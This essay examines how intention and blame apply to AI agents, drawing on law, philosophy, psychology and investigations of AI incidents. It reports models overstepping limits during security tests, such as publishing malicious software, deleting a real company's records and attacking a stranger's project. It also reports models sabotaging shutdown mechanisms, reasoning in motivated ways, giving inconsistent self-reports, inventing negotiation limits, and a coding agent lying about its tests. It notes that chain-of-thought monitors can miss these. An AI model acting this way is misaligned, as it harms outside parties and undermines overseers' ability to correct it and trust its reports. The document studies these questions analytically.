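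Their other experiment consisted of a hundred negotiations over a software licence. One agent had instructions to keep the cost down and get access to the source code, and the other to maximize revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents proposed terms nobody had suggested to them and invented budget limits and costs that weren't in their instructions.

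These results show that agents can pursue a goal flexibly, but they don't show much about the distinction between A and B. The server experiment tested whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal it was given, which A and B both do. The invented budgets are more relevant. They are hard to call honest errors, since the agent had no budget information to misread, but it may have been filling in details that buyers usually mention. Deception would be a more convincing explanation if there were evidence that the agent adjusted the supposed limit whenever this would win a better price. The experiments are also limited because an AI coding agent, Claude Code, designed and ran them and made the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering.

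Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how much the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to trust and rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, and how vulnerable its users are.

Only the first two are evidence of an aim. Opacity is an especially odd reason to call conduct intentional, because it means nobody can tell why the system acted as it did. But it can be a good reason to make the company that controls the system bear the loss, which is Gervais and Nay's main goal. They accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, and they always place responsibility on people and companies. Their factors would probably give the same result for A and B, unless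 the outage failed to happen and only B tried again.

Although Gervais and Nay reject Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI has no intentions, their proposal works much like ascribing intentions to it. In criminal law, they don't attribute intent to the AI, but argue that a company that knows its agents persist and deceive may be reckless if it deploys them without safeguards, and that refusing to test them may count as deliberate blindness. The agent's apparent purpose is then evidence of a risk the company knew about.

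They compare this with the law on animals. Courts hold a keeper strictly liable for an animal he knows to be dangerous, whether or not the animal meant harm. A company that had seen B look for ways to cause outages would be in a similar position to the owner of a dog that bites. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also want to deal with independent AI systems without making them legal persons, using a "permeable legal fiction" they call "Operational Agency".

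### The Texas law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes bans that depend on human intent. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also forbids doing so with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and says a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to prove that intent. Some other bans, such as the one on systems for infringing people's constitutional rights, apply only if the forbidden purpose is the developer's or deployer's *sole* intent.

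Suppose a chatbot has learned from user ratings to encourage vulnerable people to hurt themselves, although nobody at the company wanted this. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a court could treat the chatbot's conduct as intentional and hold the company responsible. The EU ban might also apply, because it covers effects as well as objectives. The Texas ban on encouraging self-harm wouldn't apply, though the victims might still sue for negligence.

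The Texas law uses intention to limit what the state may penalize, not as a stand-in for risk, since a well-meaning company can release a very dangerous system. That limit gives developers some certainty, and courts know how to look for human intent in emails and design documents. But the law is badly suited to harms nobody planned, which are a large part of what people worry about with learned systems. The word "sole" narrows the law further. Agent C in the earlier example moved capacity both to speed up pages and to strand customers. A developer with two purposes like C's could argue that the forbidden one wasn't its sole intent.

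### Double effect in software

Programmers once could write intention into a rule more directly. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) translated the doctrine into a formal logic that can express what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. Their program checked the doctrine's four conditions and counted a reason as serious enough if the good effects outweighed the bad by a large enough margin. In simulated trolley cases, the program allowed the agent to divert the trolley but not to push someone in front of it.

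Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought that programmers could build such checks into a new system or add them to an existing one. They sketched how this might work for a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal. The goal is written in the planner's input, and the plan lists each step and its expected effects. If A and B were planners, A's plan would go from faster pages to the extra orders, while B's would go from the outage to the stranded customers to the extra orders. A programmer could delete the outage from each plan and see whether the plan still reached the goal.

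That check doesn't require anything like introspection, and it is close to the rewritten rule about which benefits may justify a harm. The main difference is that the check applies to the agent's actual plan, whereas the rewritten rule applies to whether an adequate justification exists. If faster pages alone would have justified the move, B's plan would fail the check even though its action would pass the rewritten rule. A company could easily enforce either rule on a planner, so it would have to decide whether B's aim should count. The extra restriction protects nobody if B will never act on another plan, but if B will go on planning, its reliance on the outage is a useful warning.

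Govindarajulu and Bringsjord said that their check could work on any system, including a neural network, that exposed the parameters the check needs. This condition is the main obstacle for a language model, because training adjusts billions of numbers and labels none of them as a goal or an intended effect. The operator's instruction to raise orders is written down, but whatever leads B to favour the outage is not. A company could make the model write out a plan in the planner's format before it acts and run the check on the plan. But the check would cover only the written plan, and the model might have chosen its command for some other reason.

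## How well a model's intentions can be established

An overseer who applies a rule about aims to a language model needs a way to check what the model writes about itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to look for one after several of them got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. It first explained these incidents by citing the models' stated beliefs, and later withdrew that explanation.

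### Anthropic changes its explanation

In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Its instructions didn't specify which systems it was allowed to touch. They stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which fifteen outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one and deleted some of its records. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into a stranger's system.

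Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the first three incidents on 30 July 2026. At that point the company thought they were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, so it seemed to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the exercise.

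A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was more guarded. It suspected two faults in the models but left open how much they had known. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now attributed the models' behavior to biased reasoning (they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm). It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

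For anyone judging a model by its intentions, it matters why the model believes a system is fake. An agent that sincerely believes this neither aims to harm the system's owner nor expects to. But if it believes this only because it has explained away the evidence, it is more like a man who carries a stranger's suitcase through customs and deliberately doesn't look inside.

### Four methods and their limits

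Anthropic used four methods and stated limits for each:

- Researchers read the models' chains of thought alongside their actions. Models don't always write down everything that influences them.
- They stopped a recorded run partway through and asked the model a question, such as whether it was affecting real systems. The answers changed with the wording, and the model may have been biased in giving them.
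- They resampled, which means re-running the model from a point in the transcript, usually after editing what it had seen. The edits can't reproduce the original conditions perfectly, and a model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour.
- They used interpretability tools, which analyse the activity inside a model. One tool describes this activity in paragraphs of English but sometimes makes things up. The other measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word, so it gives only a score for single words.

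Unlike the other two methods, the first two depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly. Anthropic still trusts them most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a little surprising, since the mistake in July came from reading chains of thought. Resampling seems a better guide to what drove an action, because it works much like Ward and colleagues' test of intention.

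Language models graded most of the results, and researchers couldn't check every grade. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### What Mythos 5 believed

The Mythos 5 run consisted of nearly 1,900 actions. To find out whether the model could have recognised that it was on the real internet, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each output that the original had received, without the surrounding transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. The chain of thought in the original run clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times (about 1%), treated 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation, and didn't discuss the question for the remaining 27%.

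The gap is very large, but it doesn't prove bias by itself. The original model had been told it had no internet access and had started in an environment that really was simulated. Someone who knows she is on a film set is right to interpret a passing police car differently from someone who sees only a photograph of it. The instances that saw single outputs also had to answer a question the original could ignore.

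The model's behavior later in the run is harder to excuse. When researchers paused the transcript just after Mythos 5 had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in nearly 90% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. The model kept seeing evidence that the internet was real, but the share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It jumped back to about 40% after a summary replaced the model's earlier record for the second time. A model that was simply weighing the evidence shouldn't have become more confident that everything was fake, or changed its answer so sharply because of a summary.

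Mythos 5's answers also varied with who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of those it gave after researchers described the question as private. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched in 56% of cases to saying that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of a settled belief, but they don't show whether the model had one or what it was.

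### Whether the belief made any difference

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have made it hold back. Anthropic tested this by resampling from a point where the model was exploring its surroundings and had done nothing harmful, and from a second point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. Researchers edited the preceding output, or inserted a new one, to make the environment look more clearly real or more clearly fake.

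At the second point, evidence that the target was real raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations, whichever evidence it was given. At the first point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations, again with no clear effect from the evidence. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed either way.

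In another condition, researchers added a line saying that the system was live on the public internet, not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The table compares these results with what three explanations would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | When the target looks more real | When the target is certainly real |
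|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Acts less often | Stops |
| Aim of harming real people | Acts at least as often | Continues |
| Indifference to risk | Acts about as often | May stop or continue |
| What Mythos 5 did | Acted about as often | Stopped the original plan |

The results are strong evidence that the model did not aim to harm real people, since it was less likely to act when it was certain the target was real. They best fit indifference to risk. An honest mistake is still possible, because a model that writes that a target *might* be real may think it probably isn't. When researchers asked directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, evidence that the target was real raised the share of answers admitting this only from 10% to 17%, with wide margins of error. That figure combines both points in the transcript, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 88%, but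 the contrast suggests that what Mythos 5 "believed" depends a lot on how researchers measure it.

The finding of recklessness doesn't require an answer to that question. Nobody should publish malicious software for an exercise if there is a serious chance that strangers will install it. A model that noticed the chance and carried on was reckless even if it sincerely thought the chance was small.

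Another experiment suggests that some of this behaviour was closer to continuing what was already under way than to a considered decision. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped at once 90% of the time. When one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and after three turns, 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. A person who had decided to respect a boundary would usually still respect it three steps later. So a single test of what Mythos 5 intends could give different results depending on where researchers edit the transcript.

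### A mistaken permission and a lucky stop

Opus 4.7 had a different kind of false belief. It recognised that its target was a real company, and said so 89% of the time when Anthropic asked. But 75% of the time it said it was authorised to enter the company's system, because the system was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When researchers asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it had no such permission.

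In this case, resampling supports what the model said. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference, and Opus 4.7 still acted against the target about two-thirds of the time. A notice on the site that access wasn't permitted reduced this to about 23%, and nearly all of what remained was only reading. A note from the operator forbidding access stopped it completely. So the model's belief that it had permission drove its behaviour, whereas Mythos 5's professed belief that it was in a simulation seems to have made much less difference. Opus 4.7's belief was still careless, because in re-runs of key moments it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

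Anyone who had read only the research model's original transcript would have badly overestimated how likely it was to stop its attack. In that transcript, it looks like the most conscientious of the three because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, though it reached the wrong answer, and later stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The rate fell to zero when researchers replaced the company with a fictional one, so the stop did depend on what the model had noticed.

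It also showed some reluctance to continue. When researchers added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up when its task became impossible, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times later in the run. These attempts are better evidence of what the model was disposed to do than a remark in its chain of thought, because they would have ended the task if the command had worked.

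### The British investigation

A separate incident let a second group of researchers examine Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the model internet access for another security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The institute was cautious from the beginning about the model's state of mind. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers didn't yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

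Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the worst run with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to sixteen clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Once there were about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking him would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all sixteen. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

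This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line was enough to stop the original plan. The results may differ because Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while the British researchers put theirs in a long summary. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that Mythos 5 gives recent text much more weight.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in just three. A model may also be able to answer a question correctly but not consider it during a task. Similarly, a driver who can state the speed limit when a passenger asks may have been speeding for miles without thinking about it, and it isn't obvious whether that counts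 as knowingly speeding.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. They counted fifteen kinds of invalid argument like this. Mythos 5 used them more often than weaker Anthropic models did, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the arguments also favoured the conclusion that let it carry on.

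The last point is weaker than it sounds because the maintainer was real, so even an unbiased but clumsy reasoner would mostly have erred by calling him simulated. Running the same test with a simulated target, where continuing was acceptable, would help show whether the model mistook it for real as often. The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is better evidence that something was wrong.

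Both investigations also need outside scrutiny, especially Anthropic's, since the company was assessing its own models. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for METR's own investigation. The British institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

### What chains of thought leave out

In another hundred simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models suspected that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this in its chain of thought in only 2% of samples. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. This shows that a model can leave out of its chain of thought something it could easily have worked out, but not that it had been hiding its suspicions,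 because the question may have prompted the idea.

A model's reasoning is just as hard to interpret when it doesn't mention harm. In the recreated incident, models that went on to attack explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may have considered the harm without writing it down, or may not have considered it at all. A court would need to know which in order to find that the model had foreseen the harm.

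A model might also learn to control what its chain of thought reveals. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write there, because this could teach them to hide their real reasoning. In spring 2026 it found that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise models for their chain of thought. Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, so the monitor won't reliably catch a model that has convinced itself through such reasoning.

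Chains of thought still provide evidence of a model's intentions, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the incident at all without them. They are most useful when they include a statement that goes against the model's apparent interest, such as Opus 4.7's remark that its target was a real website. A statement that excuses what the model is about to do deserves less trust.

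Interpretability might eventually provide a way to check a model's intentions without relying on its words. In the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic examined 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of them, the tool that produces English descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The other tool found slightly more activity associated with words like "perhaps" in such passages than in comparable ones (11.6% against 8.2%). These results hint at doubts that the model didn't express, but the differences are modest and Anthropic doesn't treat them as decisive.

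The company also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, and found stable ones in 103. The tool described some of these answers as building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that it could continue, so the description may only summarise the text. Anthropic also compared answers in which the research model argued for continuing to those in which it chose to stop, and found no reliable signal in the second group. This is a useful check against random noise, but it doesn't rule out that the tool was only summarising the text, because the answers in the second group contain no argument for continuing that it could summarise.

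### Do models want to avoid being shut down?

Experiments on shutdown provide more direct evidence about a model's aims. In these experiments, a model working on a simple task learns that its computer will shut down before it can finish. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. How often models obeyed depended on the instruction's wording and position. Surprisingly, they obeyed less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions.

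Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a version of the experiment that Palisade Research, the group behind these trials, had reported earlier. It offers a simpler explanation for the results than that these models want to survive. The model has to solve maths problems and submit its answers at the end, but partway through, it learns that asking for the next problem will trigger the shutdown. It now has two instructions that it can't both follow, and nobody has told it which comes first.

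DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro several versions of the task, with 1,000 trials of each:

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It may see a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

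The 93% of trials in the first row where Gemini didn't comply were not necessarily all sabotage, because DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to save the answers or submit them early. In many of these trials, Gemini's output included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions.

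The last row is the most informative because it shows that the models did not resist shutting down when the task was already finished. By Ward and colleagues' test, they had no reason to resist once the result they were working for was secure. In the original version, then, they seem to have stayed on in order to finish the task, not because they wanted to stay on for its own sake.

DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't always eliminate it, and DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. DeepMind also accepts that the models might have a mild preference for staying on, too small to detect in such a sensitive experiment. Its explanation is well supported for the three models it tested, but Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen. Ambiguity also explains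 less well why a model interferes in 97% of trials after an explicit instruction not to, unless the model treats the instruction to finish the task as more important.

A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that resisting shutdown as a means to another goal is exactly what people should worry about. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a more capable model could decide to resist in many situations that nobody had thought to cover with an instruction. On this view, the clearer wording outweighed the model's reason for resisting without removing it. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task differs from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment is evidence only of the first.

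The researcher and the commenter disagree more about what the models' behaviour predicts than about the behaviour itself. The researcher is right that the experiment provides little evidence that the models want to survive. But the commenter's worry doesn't depend on such a desire, just as the doctrine of double effect condemns a terror bomber even if he doesn't want deaths for their own sake. A rule against pursuing survival as an end would not cover a model that sabotaged its off switch to finish some maths problems. "Allow the shutdown, even if you can't finish" covers both cases without mentioning an aim.

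### Rules about belief, aim and risk

The investigations show more about what the models could have recognised than about what they believed. That is enough to apply a rule requiring an agent to leave a system alone if the available evidence suggests that it belongs to an outsider, but not a rule that excuses any agent that thought the system was simulated. The second rule would also favour models that are good at persuading themselves. Anthropic now advises people who test its models to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." A model can decide that the second sentence is false, or that whatever it has reached must not be the internet, but the first sentence would still apply.

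The models' broad aim is much clearer, since in all four incidents they were trying to complete the exercise. Mythos 5 would therefore apparently have complied with a rule like OpenAI's ban on pursuing other objectives. A rule against aiming to harm outsiders might not have covered its publication of the package either, because the package was meant for the fictional company and its installation on fifteen outside systems was a side effect. A rule that forbade what Mythos 5 did would need to address risks to third parties, whatever the model's aim.

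Indifference to risk is the best-supported of the three findings and the easiest to write a rule about. A rule could require an agent to check who owns a system before acting on it, and to stop if the owner is still uncertain. Checking alone wouldn't have been enough, because the research model checked at length and got the answer wrong. The rule is easier to follow if the agent also has a working way to abandon the task. Developers can train for this too. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that had more training on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, including impossible ones where the right response was to give up. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, the version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 and the final model about 4.1. Anthropic could make that improvement without settling what Mythos 5 had believed.

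None of these methods is very good at establishing the intention behind a single act. Suppose the hosting company suspects that agent B moved capacity to cause the outage. It could re-run B a hundred times with the second client's service safely on a backup, and see how often B still makes the move. If B nearly always leaves the capacity alone, the company has good evidence that B tends to aim at the outage, and could retrain B or stop using it. But B might occasionally move capacity just to speed up the shop's pages, and the re-runs can't show whether the original command was one of those occasions. The re-runs also happen after the command, so B can't use them to decide whether issuing it is permissible.

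## What blame does when the agent is an AI system

People who learn that an AI agent has taken a client's service offline will probably decide whether it acted wrongly and who is to blame without waiting for a hundred re-runs. Psychologists have studied how people make these judgements, first about other people and more recently about machines. Their results bear on Thomson's and Scanlon's claim that people think intentions affect permissibility because they are confused. The results also show that ordinary people are more willing to blame machines than most philosophers think they should be.

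### Wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) compares two drunk drivers who lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree and the other hits a child. They seem to have behaved equally badly, but in Massachusetts at the time, the first could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison. Cushman suspected that people judge wrongness mainly by what an agent thought and wanted, but judge punishment partly by what happened.

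To test this, Cushman wrote eight short stories and varied three facts in each: whether the agent believed her action would cause harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal while her partner in a sculpture class is holding it, and the heat may burn the partner's hand. The first three experiments had 1,120 participants. The table shows how much of the variation in participants' ratings each fact explained in the first two experiments.

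| Question | Belief | Desire | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

On the irrelevance view, what Jenny wanted matters for blame but not for permissibility. Cushman's participants came closer to the opposite, since belief and desire together explained 84% of the variation in their permissibility ratings but only 63% in their blame ratings. A recent review, Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, also concludes that people prioritize mental states when judging how wrong an act is.

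These results count against a simple version of the confusion diagnosis. If people answered questions about permissibility by reporting how much they blamed the agent, their permissibility ratings should have matched their blame ratings, but they didn't. However, Thomson thinks people confuse permissibility with character, and Scanlon thinks they confuse it with how well someone decided. Jenny's character and decision are the same whether or not her partner lets go of the metal in time, so either confusion could produce ratings that hardly depend on the actual harm.

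The results are also mostly about belief, whereas the doctrine of double effect is about aims. What Jenny expected explained three times as much of the variation in permissibility judgments as what she wanted. Scanlon can agree that someone who expects to burn a classmate's hand may not go on welding, whatever she aims at. The results are harder for Thomson to explain, because she thought that beliefs, like intentions, were irrelevant to permissibility.

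Desire did have a clear effect of its own. But nothing in Jenny's story justifies burning anyone, so it can't be used to test whether a bad aim makes an otherwise justified act impermissible. Markoč's small survey about the bomber comes closer to testing this. Cushman and Young (2011) report that people judge a harm more severely when it is a necessary means than when it is a side effect, and attribute the difference to how intentional the harm seems. So many people apparently do accept something like double effect, even if Di Nucci couldn't find the intuition for the two bombers. This doesn't contradict Thomson and Scanlon, who deny only that people are right to think this way.

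Blame also depends on who else could have caused the harm. In Cushman's last experiment, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that they will kill him. In one version the rival is fine, and in the other he dies, but only because he was allergic to hazelnuts already in the salad. In the second version, 34.5% of participants gave the would-be poisoner no prison time, compared with 19.5% in the first. A second sample showed a larger gap, 45% against 16%. Cushman's explanation is that people look for the cause of a harm, and once they have found one, some of them stop considering anyone else's malice. When an AI agent causes a harm, people have several possible culprits to choose from.

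### Judging people and machines

César Hidalgo and colleagues ran dozens of experiments in which Americans read about an action by either a person or a machine. Their book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) concludes that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In their statistical model, a machine's rating depends almost entirely on how much harm people see, while a person's rating depends on the harm multiplied by the perceived intention, according to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. That is why people judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents.

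If this is right, most people already ignore intention when they judge machines, but not for Thomson's or Scanlon's reasons. Thomson and Scanlon would let a machine off if the harm had an adequate justification, not just because the harm was small.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) got quite different results. Their 513 participants read about a human employee, a company or a robot that uses a new fertilizer on a potato crop. The fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. The agent either knows this or doesn't, and people nearby either fall ill or are saved by heavy rain. Participants thought the action was about equally wrong for all three agents, and for each agent it mattered most whether it knew. When participants could choose "knew" in scare quotes to say that the robot knew only metaphorically, they mostly didn't.

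The robot received somewhat less blame than the human or the company. It received less when people fell ill than when nobody did, the opposite of what would happen if people judged machines by their outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people are wary of letting the responsible humans escape blame. That would fit Cushman's account, in which people respond to harm by looking for its cause. The evidence for the reversal is weak, though, because the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

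The two sets of findings may be compatible, because Hidalgo and colleagues looked at intention, whereas Stuart and Kneer varied knowledge. Chen and Xie (2026) report in *The Alignment Target Problem* that earlier research found that the more people think a machine can plan and act, the more they judge it by its intentions, as they would a human. If so, Hidalgo's principle should become less accurate as people get used to agents that visibly make plans.

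Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested the effect of a robot's abilities more directly. In all versions, the robot knows there is a 20% risk of pollution. The simplest robot has concepts such as potato and dollar, but not pollution or human health. A second robot has those two concepts as well and can reason about what people think. A third also has something like emotions. The 347 participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and adding emotions made no further difference. But they thought the action was about equally wrong in all three cases. So they were willing to say that a robot had done something wrong without being much to blame. Thomson and Scanlon insist on the same distinction between wrongness and blame for people.

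Participants also tended to blame the farming company less when its robot was more sophisticated, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Kneer and Stuart think blame may be moving from the company to the robot. A simpler explanation is that it's more careless to leave the fields to a robot that doesn't know what pollution is.

Newer studies don't settle whether intention matters in judging machines. In *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, Merz and Terrucha had participants punish human or AI decision-makers whose intentions were good or bad and whose outcomes were fair or unfair. In their preliminary findings, punishment depended mostly on outcomes, while intentions made only a marginal difference, and only for human decision-makers. This agrees with Hidalgo about machines and with Cushman that punishment depends on outcomes, but intention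 affected judgments of people much less than either of them found.

Chen and Xie asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Of those who read about a repairman, 71.1% said he may divert it, and the same share said so about an advanced robot. When the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the figure fell to 61.8%. Of those asked about the engineers instead, 62.9% said they may program the robot to do this. The differences are modest, but the robot's aim and the number of deaths had not changed. Reminding people of the engineers seems to make them stricter about the robot.

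The same survey is a reason to be cautious about all research on permissibility. Eighty-nine participants said that the agent *should* divert the train but that diverting it was impermissible. Philosophers usually consider this a contradiction, so some people evidently mean something else by "impermissible".

### Who gets the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to rate blame from 0 to 100 in stories about a hacked bank. The table shows the average ratings when the human and the AI swapped roles.

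| Story | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an AI to hack accounts | User: 87 | AI: 47 |
| An AI tells a human to hack accounts | AI: 57 | Human: 87 |
| A user tells an AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | User: 50 | AI: 74 |
| An AI tells a human to make money, and the human chooses to hack | AI: 26 | Human: 94 |

People blamed humans more than AI systems in the same role, but they still blamed an AI a good deal when it had chosen the harmful means itself. The capacity case is like the third story, because the operator asked only for more orders. In a further version, the AI hacked the accounts to pursue its own goal of gaining influence over society. Participants gave it an average blame rating of 73, almost the same as when it was carrying out the user's request. They apparently cared that the AI had chosen to hack, not whether it did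 so for the user or itself.

When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the stories, people blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. So people don't always move blame from machines to their makers. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that blame can also move in a less welcome direction. They asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for an accident among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and had to divide the fault again without it.

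When jurors who had blamed the AI divided the blame again without it, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company, in 73% of cases. Often the juror had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% the user or the victim got more than that would explain. One juror at first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's *fell* to 30%. In a real trial, that could reduce the victim's compensation. Because a machine can't pay, blaming it may leave somebody else to pay its share.

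### Whether a model can be blameworthy

People's willingness to blame machines doesn't show that blaming them makes sense. Stuart and Kneer explain that some philosophers think blame is a judgement that someone has shown ill will, some think it involves resentment or indignation, and some define it by its purpose, such as making a wrongdoer feel sorry. To many of these philosophers, blaming a robot in any of these ways sounds like a category mistake, comparable to holding a traffic jam morally responsible for making you late. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) similarly lists moral agency as one condition for blameworthiness and denies that AI has it.

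A view that defines blame by its purpose could more easily allow for blaming AI systems. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes a theory in social psychology on which blame evolved to control other people's behaviour and enforce cooperation. Retraining can control a model's behaviour, but changing how something behaves isn't enough for blame, since repairing a toaster does that too. Blame normally works by getting someone to see that they have done wrong, and it is doubtful that retraining a model does this.

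Scanlon's account of blame is the easiest to extend to a model because it doesn't require anger. It requires only that you judge that someone's attitudes have impaired your relationship with them, and that you change your own attitudes to match. The user of the coding agent that lied about its tests may stop believing its reports and stop letting it change files without asking. This looks a lot like no longer confiding in a deceitful friend.

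But the friend owed you honesty, and your relationship depended on each of you caring how the other felt about it. If you withdraw, he loses something and may try to win it back. A user who stops trusting a coding agent has lost a useful tool, but as far as anyone knows, the agent had no attitude towards the user that the lie betrayed. It seems better to say that the user has stopped relying on the agent than that their relations are impaired. A system that understood why lying was wrong and cared about having done it would be a better candidate for blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that people who think robots can't appreciate reasons have an outdated picture of AI, and cites a program that beat the world's best Go player. But skill at Go is weak evidence of an ability to appreciate moral reasons.

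Scanlon's account applies easily to the people who make and deploy models. In one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, the developer learns from tests that its AI can attack banks, but releases it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In another, the developer never runs the tests. Participants judged the two developers about equally. On Scanlon's account, both are blameworthy, but for different attitudes. The first treated a lead over its rivals as a good enough reason to put strangers' savings at risk, while the second didn't care enough to find out whether there was a risk.

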